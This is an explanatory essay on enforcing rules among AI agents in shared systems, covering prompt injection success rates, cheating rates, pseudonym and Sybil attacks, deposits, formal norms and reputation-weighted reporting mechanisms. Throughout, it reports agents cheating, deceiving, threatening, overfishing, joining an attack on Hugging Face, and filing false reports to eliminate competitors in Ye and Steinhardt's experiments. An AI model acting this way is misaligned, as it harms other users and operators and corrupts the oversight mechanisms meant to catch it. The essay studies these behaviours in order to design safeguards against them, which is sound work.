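An honest agent can still be dangerous if others can hijack it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, which in a shared system may come from any other member. According to Fakti.bg, these attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's newest models did well on this test but had middling cheating rates, between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, a difference that a single safety certificate would hide.

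Scores also go out of date. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs and its successor in 4.1 percent. But on matched tasks in CheatBench, earlier models cheated less than newer ones even when they found an opportunity. An upgrade can change behavior in either direction, so a certificate should probably lapse whenever the operator changes the model.

### Why newcomers pay for past offenders

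*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when anyone can freely take a new name. In its model, players from a large population meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Cooperation can survive, but only through a convention that newcomers accept poor treatment from established members. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation if players occasionally make mistakes.

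In the fishing example, permanent expulsion gave complying a higher expected payoff than overfishing once the probability *p* of another round exceeded 0.4. But if an expelled agent can return at once under a free new name, it can overfish every round and earn 5 each time instead of 3, so expulsion no longer deters it.

Now suppose that every newcomer has to keep to the limit in its first round while its established partner overfishes, which gives the newcomer 0. After that round it counts as established. An established agent that overfishes gets 5 now, 0 in the next round under its new name, and 3 in each round after that. If it complies, it gets 3 throughout. Comparing the two over the first two rounds is enough, since they are the same afterwards:

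3 + 3*p* ≥ 5, so *p* ≥ 2/3.

Dues therefore restore the deterrent, but only for agents that expect to stay longer than before. An honest newcomer also loses 3 in its first round, while the established member gains 2, so together they earn 5 instead of 6. The host can't exempt the honest newcomer because it can't tell it apart from an offender that has just changed its name.

The trial period with limited permissions, discussed earlier as a way to limit damage, is also a form of dues. If a newcomer can earn only 5 a round for its first four rounds while an established member earns 10, anyone who takes a new name forgoes 20 in earnings, even if registration is free.

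### One operator posing as many

An operator can also use several names at once. If the limit at the lake is 10 tons per member, a company that registers three agents can take 30 tons without any of them breaking the rule. In a 2002 paper, John Douceur named this the "Sybil attack" after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

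A system can test whether two identities belong to different computers by giving both a demanding puzzle at the same moment. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass for ten members. If the puzzles come at different times, one computer can solve them one after another and pass for any number of members. Vouching doesn't help much either, because if a system accepts anyone five members recommend, five false members can bring in as many more as they like.

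This problem is worse with AI agents because they are easy to copy. Tomašev and colleagues note that operators may delete and restart agents, and that agents may be copied or create sub-agents. This makes it unclear what a host should ban. An operator can get around a ban on the key by generating a new one, while a ban on the underlying model would also exclude every other operator that uses it, including those whose agents behaved well.

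A ban on the owner seems the most sensible of these, because it also covers new keys, copies and modified versions. Tomašev and colleagues would also link an agent to an owner when other agents helped create it. A host could also set limits per owner, so that three agents from one company share a single catch limit of 10 tons. The owner can still get a new name by setting up a second company or paying someone else to register, but requiring a legal identity makes this more expensive.

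Recent work on agent identity mostly builds on the standards that people already use to log in to websites. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent carry linked credentials that identify its user and the agent itself, and state what the user has authorised it to do. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. Such credentials help a host find out who sent an agent and with what authority. To keep out a banned owner, the host must also check that the person or company behind a new credential is not one it has already banned.

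### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose that cheating once gains an agent 100. The host detects it with probability *d*, and then confiscates a deposit *D* and expels the agent, which must pay *c* for a new identity. If the agent keeps the 100 even when caught, its expected profit from cheating is

100 − *d*(*D* + *c*),

which is zero when *D* = 100/*d* − *c*. If the host can also take back the gain from an agent it catches, the required deposit falls to 100(1 − *d*)/*d* − *c*.

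| Detection rate | New identity is free | New identity costs 20 | New identity is free, host takes back the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 80 percent | 125 | 105 | 25 |
| 50 percent | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 980 | 900 |

Charging 20 for an identity lowers the required deposit by 20 in every row, which makes a noticeable difference only when detection is good. Raising the detection rate from 10 to 50 percent lowers the deposit by 800. A host also needs a much smaller deposit if it can take back the gain by delaying payment until it has checked the work.

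Deposits have an advantage over reputation when one operator poses as many, because ten identities need ten deposits. They are weak against an agent that profits from the system's failure. If a competitor would gain 10,000 from ruining a marketplace and the host catches half of such attacks, the host would need a deposit of 20,000 to offset the gain, and few honest sellers could afford to join.

The overseer's mistakes also hurt honest agents. If the overseer wrongly confiscates the deposit in 1 percent of honest deals, a deposit of 1,000 costs an honest agent 10 per deal on average. An agent that earns 8 per deal would stay away. With a deposit of 200, the expected loss is 2 and the agent would join. A host with poor detection may therefore have no deposit that deters cheats without driving out honest agents.

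### Privacy and small operators

Deposits and legal identity can partly replace each other. A host that knows an agent's owner can sue for damages, so it needs a smaller deposit. If the deposit already covers the possible harm, the host has less need to know who owns the agent. Tomašev and colleagues would require identity from everyone and deposits for high-consequence tasks, but for modest risks a host could let operators choose either one. A small firm might prefer to identify itself, while a wealthy firm that wants to keep its business private might prefer to pay a deposit.

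Privacy matters here because Tomašev and colleagues also want a permanent, tamper-proof record of agents' transactions and decisions. Anyone with access to both that record and a directory of owners could learn a company's suppliers, prices and plans. Friedman and Resnick described a way to enforce bans without revealing names. An intermediary checks each person once and issues them one pseudonym per system, using encryption that prevents even the intermediary from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. An operator could use the same pseudonym for all its agents, so banning that pseudonym would exclude every copy.

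This would suit a system in which the worst damage is small, since there is nobody to sue for damage beyond the deposit. A wrongful ban also becomes more serious, because an operator that can't replace its pseudonym can't start again under a new one and needs a way to appeal.

Either method gives a lot of power to whoever issues identities. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the market's central infrastructure and use its safeguards against others. Douceur's result suggests that a host can't simply do without a central issuer. Several competing issuers would spread the power, but an expelled operator could then get a new identity from another issuer unless the issuers shared records of whom they had served.

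Fixed costs burden small operators most. If certification costs 10,000 a year, it adds 100 to each job for an operator that does 100 jobs a year, but only 0.10 for one that does 100,000. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules that account for an operator's size, and suggest that insurers could base premiums on risk. With insurance, a small operator wouldn't have to lock up a large deposit, but an insurer could keep the operator out by refusing to cover it.

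A host can lower these barriers by asking for little at first. An agent that only reads public listings might need just a key, while one that moves other people's money would need a known owner, a current certificate and a deposit. The host has to base these requirements on the damage an agent could do with its permissions, because a small operator's agent with access to the payment system can do as much harm as a large company's.

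## What counts as rule-breaking, and what counts as disruption?

A host can't fairly confiscate a deposit or expel an agent for a violation unless it can say which rule the agent broke. Some rules are precise enough for a program to check, while others need a judge. An agent can also do serious damage without breaking any rule.

### Rules that a program can check

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, build a norm from a condition *C* that switches it on, something *X* that it prohibits or requires, and a deadline *D* that switches it off. They treat the history of a system as a sequence of states *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₘ. A history violates a prohibition if there are two states *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, with *i* ≤ *j*, such that

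*C* holds at *s*ᵢ, *X* holds at *s*ⱼ, and *D* holds at no state strictly between them.

A rule for the lake might be "once the authority has closed the lake, do not fish until it reopens". Suppose the authority closes the lake in March and reopens it in May. An agent that fishes in April or May breaks the rule, but one that fishes in June does not. Fishing in May breaks it because no reopening falls strictly between March and May. Many members would probably read the rule differently, which is a good reason to write it out formally.

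A history violates an obligation if the condition holds, the deadline arrives, and the agent has not done *X* at any point from when the condition held to the deadline. For example, an agent that lands fish might have to report its catch by the end of the month.

Norms of this form can't depend on how many times a state repeats. Suppose the lake's records show only whether a boat was out or in port each month. No norm can then allow a boat to go out for one month before resting but forbid it to go out for two, because both histories contain the same states in the same order. Dell'Anna and colleagues give a similar pair of histories. To enforce such a limit, the host would have to record more, such as the number of trips so far.

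A host often can't prohibit the harm itself either. A traffic authority wants to avoid collisions, but drivers don't directly control whether they collide, so the authority has to prohibit something they do control, such as high speed. Similarly, no single fishing agent controls the size of the stock. A host with good records could label past histories as good or bad and search for a norm that every bad history violates and no good one does. Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, though a host with few rules and short histories might still be able to solve it.

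### Counting repeated violations

A host that expels agents only after several violations needs a way to count them. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) point out that some earlier formal systems recorded only whether a violation existed, so they could not record a second one. Mellema and Dignum label each violation with the agent, the norm and the time, and distinguish violations by acting from violations by failing to act.

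They count failures to act by comparing the number of deadlines that have passed with the number of times the agent did what it had to do. For example, a tenant who has paid rent once when two deadlines have passed has one violation, while a tenant who paid twice before the first deadline has none.

Acts raise a different problem, because one act can fit several descriptions. An agent that throws a can on the ground has both thrown a can and littered, and Mellema and Dignum's logic produces a separate violation for each description. A host that expels agents for a second offence should therefore count violations of the same norm at the same time as one offence. Otherwise, it might expel an agent for throwing a single can.

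In this system a violation stays on the record permanently, but the agent can repair it. The litterer can pick up the can, and a second norm imposes a fine only if the litterer leaves the plaza without doing so. At the lake, an agent that accidentally landed 12 tons could take 8 the next month. The host would still have to decide whether a repaired violation counts towards expulsion.

### Rules that need a judge

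A marketplace might have a rule against deceptive claims, but a program can't check that rule as simply as it can check a catch limit. *Metis AI* (2026) applies the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea of "open texture" to such rules, which have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases. Listing a broken laptop as working is clearly deceptive, but it's less clear whether it's deceptive to call a laptop "barely used" after a year of weekly use.

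A host can reduce the doubt by telling the judge how to handle such cases. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives a judge nine rules and asks for a finding of "match" only if the agent clearly broke at least one. For some rules the violation must also be material, which in law usually means important enough to affect someone's decision. Borderline boasting does not count, nor does a dishonest strategy that the agent considered and clearly rejected. A strategy that the agent adopted in its reasoning counts even if the agent never fully carried it out.

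A host could also find its vaguest rules before any agent arrives by giving the same cases to several judges and seeing where they disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. It takes the five rules that a panel of interpreters disagreed on most and tests whether instructions modelled on legal methods of interpretation make the panel's judgments more consistent.

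Agents may be bad at picking up unwritten norms. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents had to follow a community's invented norms to gain access to its debates. They failed to learn the norms, even though doing so would have made their answers more accurate. They also copied other members' irrelevant habits along with the enforced rules, and continued when the researchers penalised this. A newcomer that breaks an unwritten rule may therefore not have noticed it. This result suggests that a host should state its rules explicitly rather than rely on AI systems to learn from sanctions what a community accepts, as Leibo and colleagues hope they will.

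### Damage without a violation

An honest agent can ruin a joint task by mistake. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) introduces a game in which agents try to identify a culprit among 20 suspects. Each agent knows a few facts about the culprit, and on its turn it can share a fact, skip or accuse someone. An accusation ends the game for everyone, so one confused agent can end it before the others have shared what they know. That agent has the same goal as its teammates and breaks no rule, since it may accuse someone on any of its turns.

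Barbi and colleagues call such an agent "rogue", but they identify it by its uncertainty. When an agent is about to act, their monitor measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over the possible choices, and uses this to estimate the team's chance of success. If the estimate is too low, the monitor restarts the game. With one restart allowed, success rates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points across three models and two versions of the game. In the fishing simulation, where catches can't be undone, the monitor only made the agents repeat their last discussion, and results improved by up to 20 percent. In programming, they report a gain of at most 2.5 percent.

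The models in these experiments are old, but the choice of remedy still makes sense. Threatening a penalty would do little to deter an agent that is merely confused, and expelling it would deprive the team of information that only it has.

Other agents disrupt a system on purpose. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, describe six kinds of uncooperative behaviour:

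- greedy exploitation, which means taking more than a fair share
- strategic deception, such as making promises the agent does not intend to keep
- threats
- punishment, which means harming others who break rules or compete, even at a cost to oneself
- first-mover advantage, which means acting early so that the others have little choice but to accept less
- panic buying, which means taking too much for fear that the others will do so first.

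They ran the fishing simulation and two similar ones with one such agent in each group of four, and compared the results with those of fully cooperative groups. The figures for uncooperative groups are averages over the six behaviours.

| Model | Rounds survived, cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative agent | Average catch per agent, cooperative | Average catch per agent, one uncooperative agent |
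|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 120 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 120 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 58 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise this as a contrast between perfectly stable cooperative groups and rapid collapse, but only the two GPT models were perfectly stable without a disrupter. Mistral 7B emptied the lake in one round either way. The disrupters also had unusual help from another model, which wrote their plans in advance, scored them partly on how hard they would be to detect, and revised them after every round. The results therefore show how much damage a determined disrupter could do to these groups, but not how often one would appear.

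Whether these behaviours are violations depends on the host's rules. A catch limit would cover greed, early grabbing and panic buying whenever the agent exceeded it, but not an agent that kept to the limit and used lies or threats to make the others fish less. Groups collapsed fastest with greedy and first-mover agents, whose behaviour is easy to prohibit with a numerical limit, and lasted longer with a deceptive agent.

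Punishment did the least damage, because the agent acted only after someone else had overfished. The punishment could still be far out of proportion to the offence. In one plan, the punishing agent keeps to 8 units until another agent takes 15, and then takes 40 in every remaining round. A host that leaves enforcement to its members therefore needs to limit how they may respond to a violation.

Damage can also come from many acts that are harmless on their own. Suppose a sixth company joins the lake and the limit remains 10 tons per member. The six agents together take 60 tons a month, which empties the lake as quickly as when one of five agents took a double share, even though every agent has now kept to the rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that, because such failures can't be divided up among individual agents, rules have to address the system as a whole.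 The host of the lake needs a limit on the total catch, or a limit per member that falls when membership grows.

### Who is the offender?

A host may have a clear rule and clear evidence of harm but still not know whom to hold responsible. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call this the attribution problem. Investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but it is extremely hard to trace an AI system's collusion to particular parts of a model or episodes of its training. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes interacting agents as "two-layered black boxes", because each agent's workings and the interactions between agents are both opaque. A host could easily punish an operator that neither programmed nor expected the conduct.

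Violations are also hard to count because there is no accepted threshold at which a modified agent becomes a new one. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer whose "Model A" receives a sanction and who then deploys "Model A.1", with 1 percent of its parameters changed, to clear its reputation. If A.1 then breaks a rule, the host can record a "second offence by agent A" only if it treats A.1 as the same agent. The host could attach the record to the operator, as it would a ban, but then an operator that had fixed the fault would gain nothing by doing so.

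*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. In such a case, the offender could be each running copy (or *instance*), the model or the operator.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the answer depends on what the host wants to achieve. To make a person or company responsible, the host needs "thin" identity, which links each act to a human. To deter the agent itself, the host needs "thick" identity, which groups AI systems by their shared goals. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this doesn't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly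 take the blame for Betty, so the only effective penalty is one that affects both.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Three agents that fish for one company and share its catch should count as one offender. Otherwise, two can keep fishing while the third is suspended. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, three copies of one model attacked each other because their tasks were incompatible, and penalising one copy for another's attack would have rewarded the attacker.

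A host can rarely see what goals a group of agents shares. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and humans would own. Every official act would need the company's digital certificate, and penalties would come out of its assets. They expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste the company's assets. This prediction is plausible but untested, and it assumes that agents value the company's future resources.

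Idowu and colleagues still have difficulty distinguishing cooperation from collusion. Anthropic's sellers, for example, matched each other's prices using public listings, and reading a competitor's prices is normally allowed. Agents may also act alike because they share training data or respond to the same events, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of an agreement. Market experiments avoid this problem by measuring how far prices rise above the competitive level, but the host of a new kind of market may not know that level. If the host penalises every sign of coordination, agents may stop cooperating in ways that benefit everyone.

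### Three tests for a breach

Suppose a marketplace prohibits deceptive claims, and an agent is selling a laptop whose battery lasts four hours. The host could test whether the agent meant to deceive (intent), whether it posted a false claim (conduct), or whether a buyer suffered a loss (effect). The tests give different results in four cases.

| Case | Intent | Conduct | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
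| The agent copies "ten hours" from the manufacturer in good faith, and a buyer relies on it | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| The agent posts "ten hours" knowing it is false, but nobody buys | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| The agent decides to post "ten hours", but the upload fails | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| The agent posts "four hours", and a buyer misreads it as fourteen | No breach | No breach | Breach |

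The intent test excuses the agent that copied a false figure, although its buyers need protection as much as anyone. It also depends on evidence that a host usually lacks. Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove whether a language model intended to collude or arrived at a profitable pattern by accident. A judge that can read an agent's reasoning might find that the agent adopted a plan to deceive, but in an open system the agent's operator may not share it. Harmful strategies can also develop without any instruction. Arbel and colleagues cite a study in which agents trained to trade stocks developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, which push up a price to sell at the top.

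The conduct test is the easiest to apply, but it treats an honest mistake like a lie. It also misses harmful conduct that the host did not think to prohibit, such as threats at a lake where the only rule is a catch limit.

Under the effect test, an agent's record depends on luck. The lying seller escapes blame because nobody happened to buy, and the honest one is blamed for a buyer's mistake. At the lake with six members, the test would show that the fishery had collapsed but could not identify an offender.

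A host should probably decide whether an agent has broken a rule by looking at its conduct, and set the severity of the penalty using any evidence of intent. Effects are more useful for judging the rule itself. If agents obey a rule and the harm it was meant to prevent still happens, the host should change the rule.

### Changing a rule that permits harm

In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna and colleagues classify changes to a rule by how they affect the set of histories that violate it. A *relaxation* only removes histories from this set, a *strengthening* only adds them, and any other change is an *alteration*.

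On their slow road, drivers who obey the speed limit miss the 35-minute target, so the designer needs to relax the limit. Raising it from 15 to 20 kilometres an hour would cut the trip to 30 minutes. The designer could also apply the limit only in heavy traffic, or only on the first half of the road. With the last option, the first half takes 20 minutes, and a driver who covers the second half at 20 kilometres an hour or more meets the target.

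Dell'Anna and colleagues note that reducing the fine from 10,000 euros to 5 would have a similar effect, because more drivers would break the limit. This seems a poor solution for a host that expels repeat offenders, because the drivers who best served the road's purpose would build up records of violations.

With six members, the lake's catch limit needs strengthening. If the limit falls from 10 tons per member to about 8.3, the total catch returns to 50 tons and the stock recovers every month. Any catch that broke the old limit also breaks the new one, and so does a catch of 9 tons, which used to be legal.

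The effects of altering a rule are harder to predict, because the change can forbid conduct that was allowed and allow conduct that was forbidden. For instance, a rule on a narrow road might make cars from one end wait for cars from the other. If the queue grows too long, the host could reverse the priority, but a queue might then grow at the other end.

Regulators of human markets sometimes change a rule without punishing anyone. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 European case in which container shipping companies publicly announced future price increases, which could help them coordinate. The European Commission imposed no fines, but it made the companies stop publishing price intentions that did not bind them. A marketplace could similarly limit what sellers' agents may announce. It should not ban all communication, though, because communication sharply raised cooperation in Seyedin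 and colleagues' experiments.

Members may have accepted the existing rule and built their agents around it, so a host has reason to change it as little as possible. But Dell'Anna and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper that finding the smallest change that separates good histories from bad ones is NP-complete, so a host will probably have to try a modest change and watch the results.

A strengthened rule should apply only to later conduct. If a host could expel an agent under a rule written after the agent acted, no agent could protect itself by complying. Before the new rule takes effect, the host can still pause an agent to stop the damage, much as Barbi and colleagues' monitor interrupted a confused agent, but it has no violation to record.

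## Who reports violations, and can the reports be trusted?

A host can act only on violations that somebody notices. Few hosts can inspect everything themselves, so many would want members to watch each other. Watching takes effort, though, and everyone shares the benefit. Suppose an agent at the lake gives up 1 ton of fishing to inspect the other boats, and the inspection prevents 4 tons of overfishing, which the five companies later share equally. The group gains 3 tons overall, but the inspector gets back only 0.8 tons. Each agent would rather leave the job to another, so monitoring is also prone to free riding.

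### Paying members to watch

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, propose funding monitoring with fees that agents pay in advance to use the system. They point out that in many open systems a host can't fund inspectors from fines, because an agent that owes a fine can leave and rejoin under another name.

One example is a website where agents post content. In each round, one agent wants to post and pays a token, a virtual coin usable only on the site. Other agents volunteer to check the post before it appears, and the system picks one of them at random. If the checker finds a violation, the system discards the post and gives the checker 1/*b* tokens, where *b* is the share of posts that break the rules. If one post in five breaks the rules, the reward is 5 tokens. The checker finds a violation one time in five, so it earns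 an average of one token per check, enough to pay for one post of its own.

Agents volunteer when they are running low on tokens, so nobody would need to volunteer if too many tokens were in circulation. If there were too few, agents often couldn't afford to post. Alechina and colleagues keep the total constant by giving each fee to a randomly chosen member and taking each reward from another randomly chosen member. Members can therefore be charged for violations they didn't commit, but if violations are accidental and equally common among members, everyone pays the same on average. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled quickly and then stayed stable.

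Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent that has spent all its tokens gains nothing by returning under a new name. To get more, it would still have to check other agents' posts or wait to receive another agent's fee. Starting without tokens is another form of the dues imposed on newcomers when agents can change names freely.

The scheme has a second equilibrium, in which nobody checks anything and everybody posts. No agent gains by volunteering alone, so a host would have to announce the scheme and get enough members to follow it from the start.

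### Why some violations remain

If violations are accidental, members can stop every violation by checking every post. If agents break the rules on purpose, Alechina and colleagues proved that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. If checkers caught every violation, agents would have no reason to break the rules. Checkers would then find nothing, earn nothing and stop checking, so agents could break the rules without being caught.

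The system can still keep violations rare by checking posts at random after agents submit them. Suppose an acceptable post is worth 1 to its author and a prohibited one is worth 2. If the system checks half of all posts, a prohibited post is worth nothing half of the time, so its average value is 1 and the author gains nothing by breaking the rule. In general, if a prohibited post is worth *κ*, the system has to check a share of 1 − 1/*κ*. It could check less often if offenders lost a deposit as well as the post.

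The host also chooses a violation rate to tolerate, say 1 percent, and sets the reward at 100 tokens so that checking still earns one token on average. If violations rise to 2 percent, the system checks 75 percent of posts, which makes breaking the rules unprofitable. If they fall to half a percent, it stops checking until violations are profitable again. The host needs a few violations because the checkers would otherwise have no income.

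All of this assumes that a checker can easily prove a violation, for instance by pointing to a copied image. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, note that a false claim then earns nothing, so a rational agent has no reason to make one. This would work for a catch limit at a lake with good records, but not for a rule against deceptive claims, where someone has to judge the evidence and the accuser might gain from getting rid of the accused.

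### Agents that report their competitors

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, built three simulated environments to test what language-model agents do when they can report each other.

| Environment | What agents do | What earns a reward | Source of the rules | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Advertise an assigned product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies | 16 to 64 |
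| Chatbots | Answer the same request as a rival | Winning a vote of 5 simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | 16 to 64 |
| Fishing | Choose a catch from a shared lake | Fish caught | A United Nations code for fisheries | 4 to 20 |

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and half of the agents were good and half were bad. Any agent could report another but had to give a reason. The penalty was removal, and a removed agent earned nothing from then on. The agents could see who had been removed but not who had made the reports.

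Ye and Steinhardt created four kinds of bad agent. They trained the first on bad advice and insecure code, which are unrelated to advertising or fishing, and trained matching good agents on good advice and secure code. They gave the other three kinds aggressive instructions. They told the second to win at all costs, also hinted to the third that it could use enforcement to eliminate competitors, and explicitly told the fourth to use reports to eliminate them. Combining the four kinds with three environments gave 12 settings.

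At first, the system removed every agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad data filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did, although their training had included nothing about reporting. One of these agents reasoned that it should report an agent whose product competed with its own. Because of the false reports, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

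At the lake, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. An advertiser gains customers when any competitor disappears, whether or not that competitor broke a rule, while a fishing agent gains most from removing whoever overfishes. A host might therefore trust reports more when the violation directly harms the agent that reports it. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because agents told to win at all costs filed many false reports at the same lake, and most of the population was gone within three rounds.

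The problem does not seem specific to one model, since agents built on GPT-OSS-120B behaved similarly to those in the main experiments, which used a version of Qwen3. False reporting was also about as common among 16 agents as among 64. Bad agents occasionally threatened competitors in private messages or asked others to report a third agent, so a host that looks only at the reports would miss part of the abuse.

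The instructions may partly explain the chatbot result. Agents there rarely reported anyone in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt told all of them, in a single sentence, to think about improving their rank and about whether their last opponent deserved a report. This wording could have suggested that the two were connected. However, the good agents received the same instructions, and the social media result does not depend on that wording.

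Some of the reports counted as false were probably true. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to judge which agents had broken a rule, and it missed 20 to 24 percent of the violators that a more expensive judge found. A report against an agent it missed would count as false. This should affect reports from good and bad agents alike, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

### Five ways to handle a report

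Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. *Naive*, just described, removes every reported agent. *Checked* removes a reported agent only if a small language model, the verifier, finds a clear violation in the agent's actions from the last three rounds. A false report will often fail, but it carries no penalty, so the reporter can try again in the next round.

Repeated false reports matter because the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly finds a violation in 5 percent of checks on innocent agents, independently each time. An innocent agent then has a 14 percent chance of removal after three false reports and a 64 percent chance after 20.

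*Backfire* adds a rule that the system removes a reporter if the verifier rejects its report. This deters abuse, but it punishes one honest mistake as severely as a campaign of false reports against a competitor. The system may also remove a reporter whose report was accurate, if the verifier rejects it by mistake.

*RepVote* gives each agent a reputation as a reporter,

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

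where *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. When it reports someone, its reputation is added to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the accused once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a lower reputation needs others to report the same target. After the check, the score returns to zero and the reporters' reputations rise or fall.

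An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true and false reports. If it files two accurate reports for every false one, its reputation returns to 2/3 each time, and it can go on doing this forever. *EscRepVote* closes this gap by making each false report count for more than the one before:

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* · *f*(*f* + 1)/2).

The first false report adds *k* to the denominator, the second adds 2*k*, and the third adds 3*k*. The main experiments used *k* = 3.

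Under RepVote, an agent with three valid reports and two false ones has a reputation of 5/8, or 0.625, which is just below the threshold, so almost any second reporter would be enough to trigger a check. Under EscRepVote, the two false reports add 3 + 6 = 9 to the denominator, which lowers the agent's reputation to 5/15, or about 0.33. The agent then needs support from others with a combined reputation of at least 1/3.

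The next table shows how many valid reports an agent needs to get back to 2/3.

| False reports | Valid reports needed, RepVote | Valid reports needed, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 330 |

An agent that files 300 reports and wants to keep its reputation at 2/3 or above can include 100 false ones under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

The same arithmetic eventually makes honest agents' reports count for little. Ye and Steinhardt proved that under EscRepVote, the reputation of any agent with a constant share of false reports falls towards zero, however small that share is. If the verifier rejects 5 percent of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.38 after 400. Simulations of 15 rounds are probably too short for this to matter, but a marketplace that runs for years would have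 to stop counting old mistakes, which would also let an abuser who waits long enough start again.

### How the mechanisms performed

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the shares of violators and compliant agents that each one removed over the rounds. They turned these shares into a score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. The scores below are averages over eight runs, with the best in each row in bold.

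| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, trained on bad data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
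| Chatbots, trained on bad data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, trained on bad data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
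| Fishing, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Checking reports helped in 11 of the 12 settings and made no visible difference in the other. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and third in one, where it scored almost the same as RepVote. Its lowest score was 1.77, while every other mechanism scored below 1.3 in at least one setting.

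Backfire was the best mechanism in five of the six settings where the instructions suggested abusing reports. It works best against the most blatant abuse, because agents that file many false reports soon get themselves removed. But against chatbots trained on bad data, it had the worst score in the table, 0.72, and removing agents at random would have done better. With social media agents told to win, it removed about the same share of violators as EscRepVote but roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

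Under EscRepVote, an agent that makes a false report loses influence but is never removed for it. The system removes the agent if other agents' reports reveal a violation. This can be slower, but an honest mistake does much less harm. A host that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect should probably prefer EscRepVote, which also used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings.

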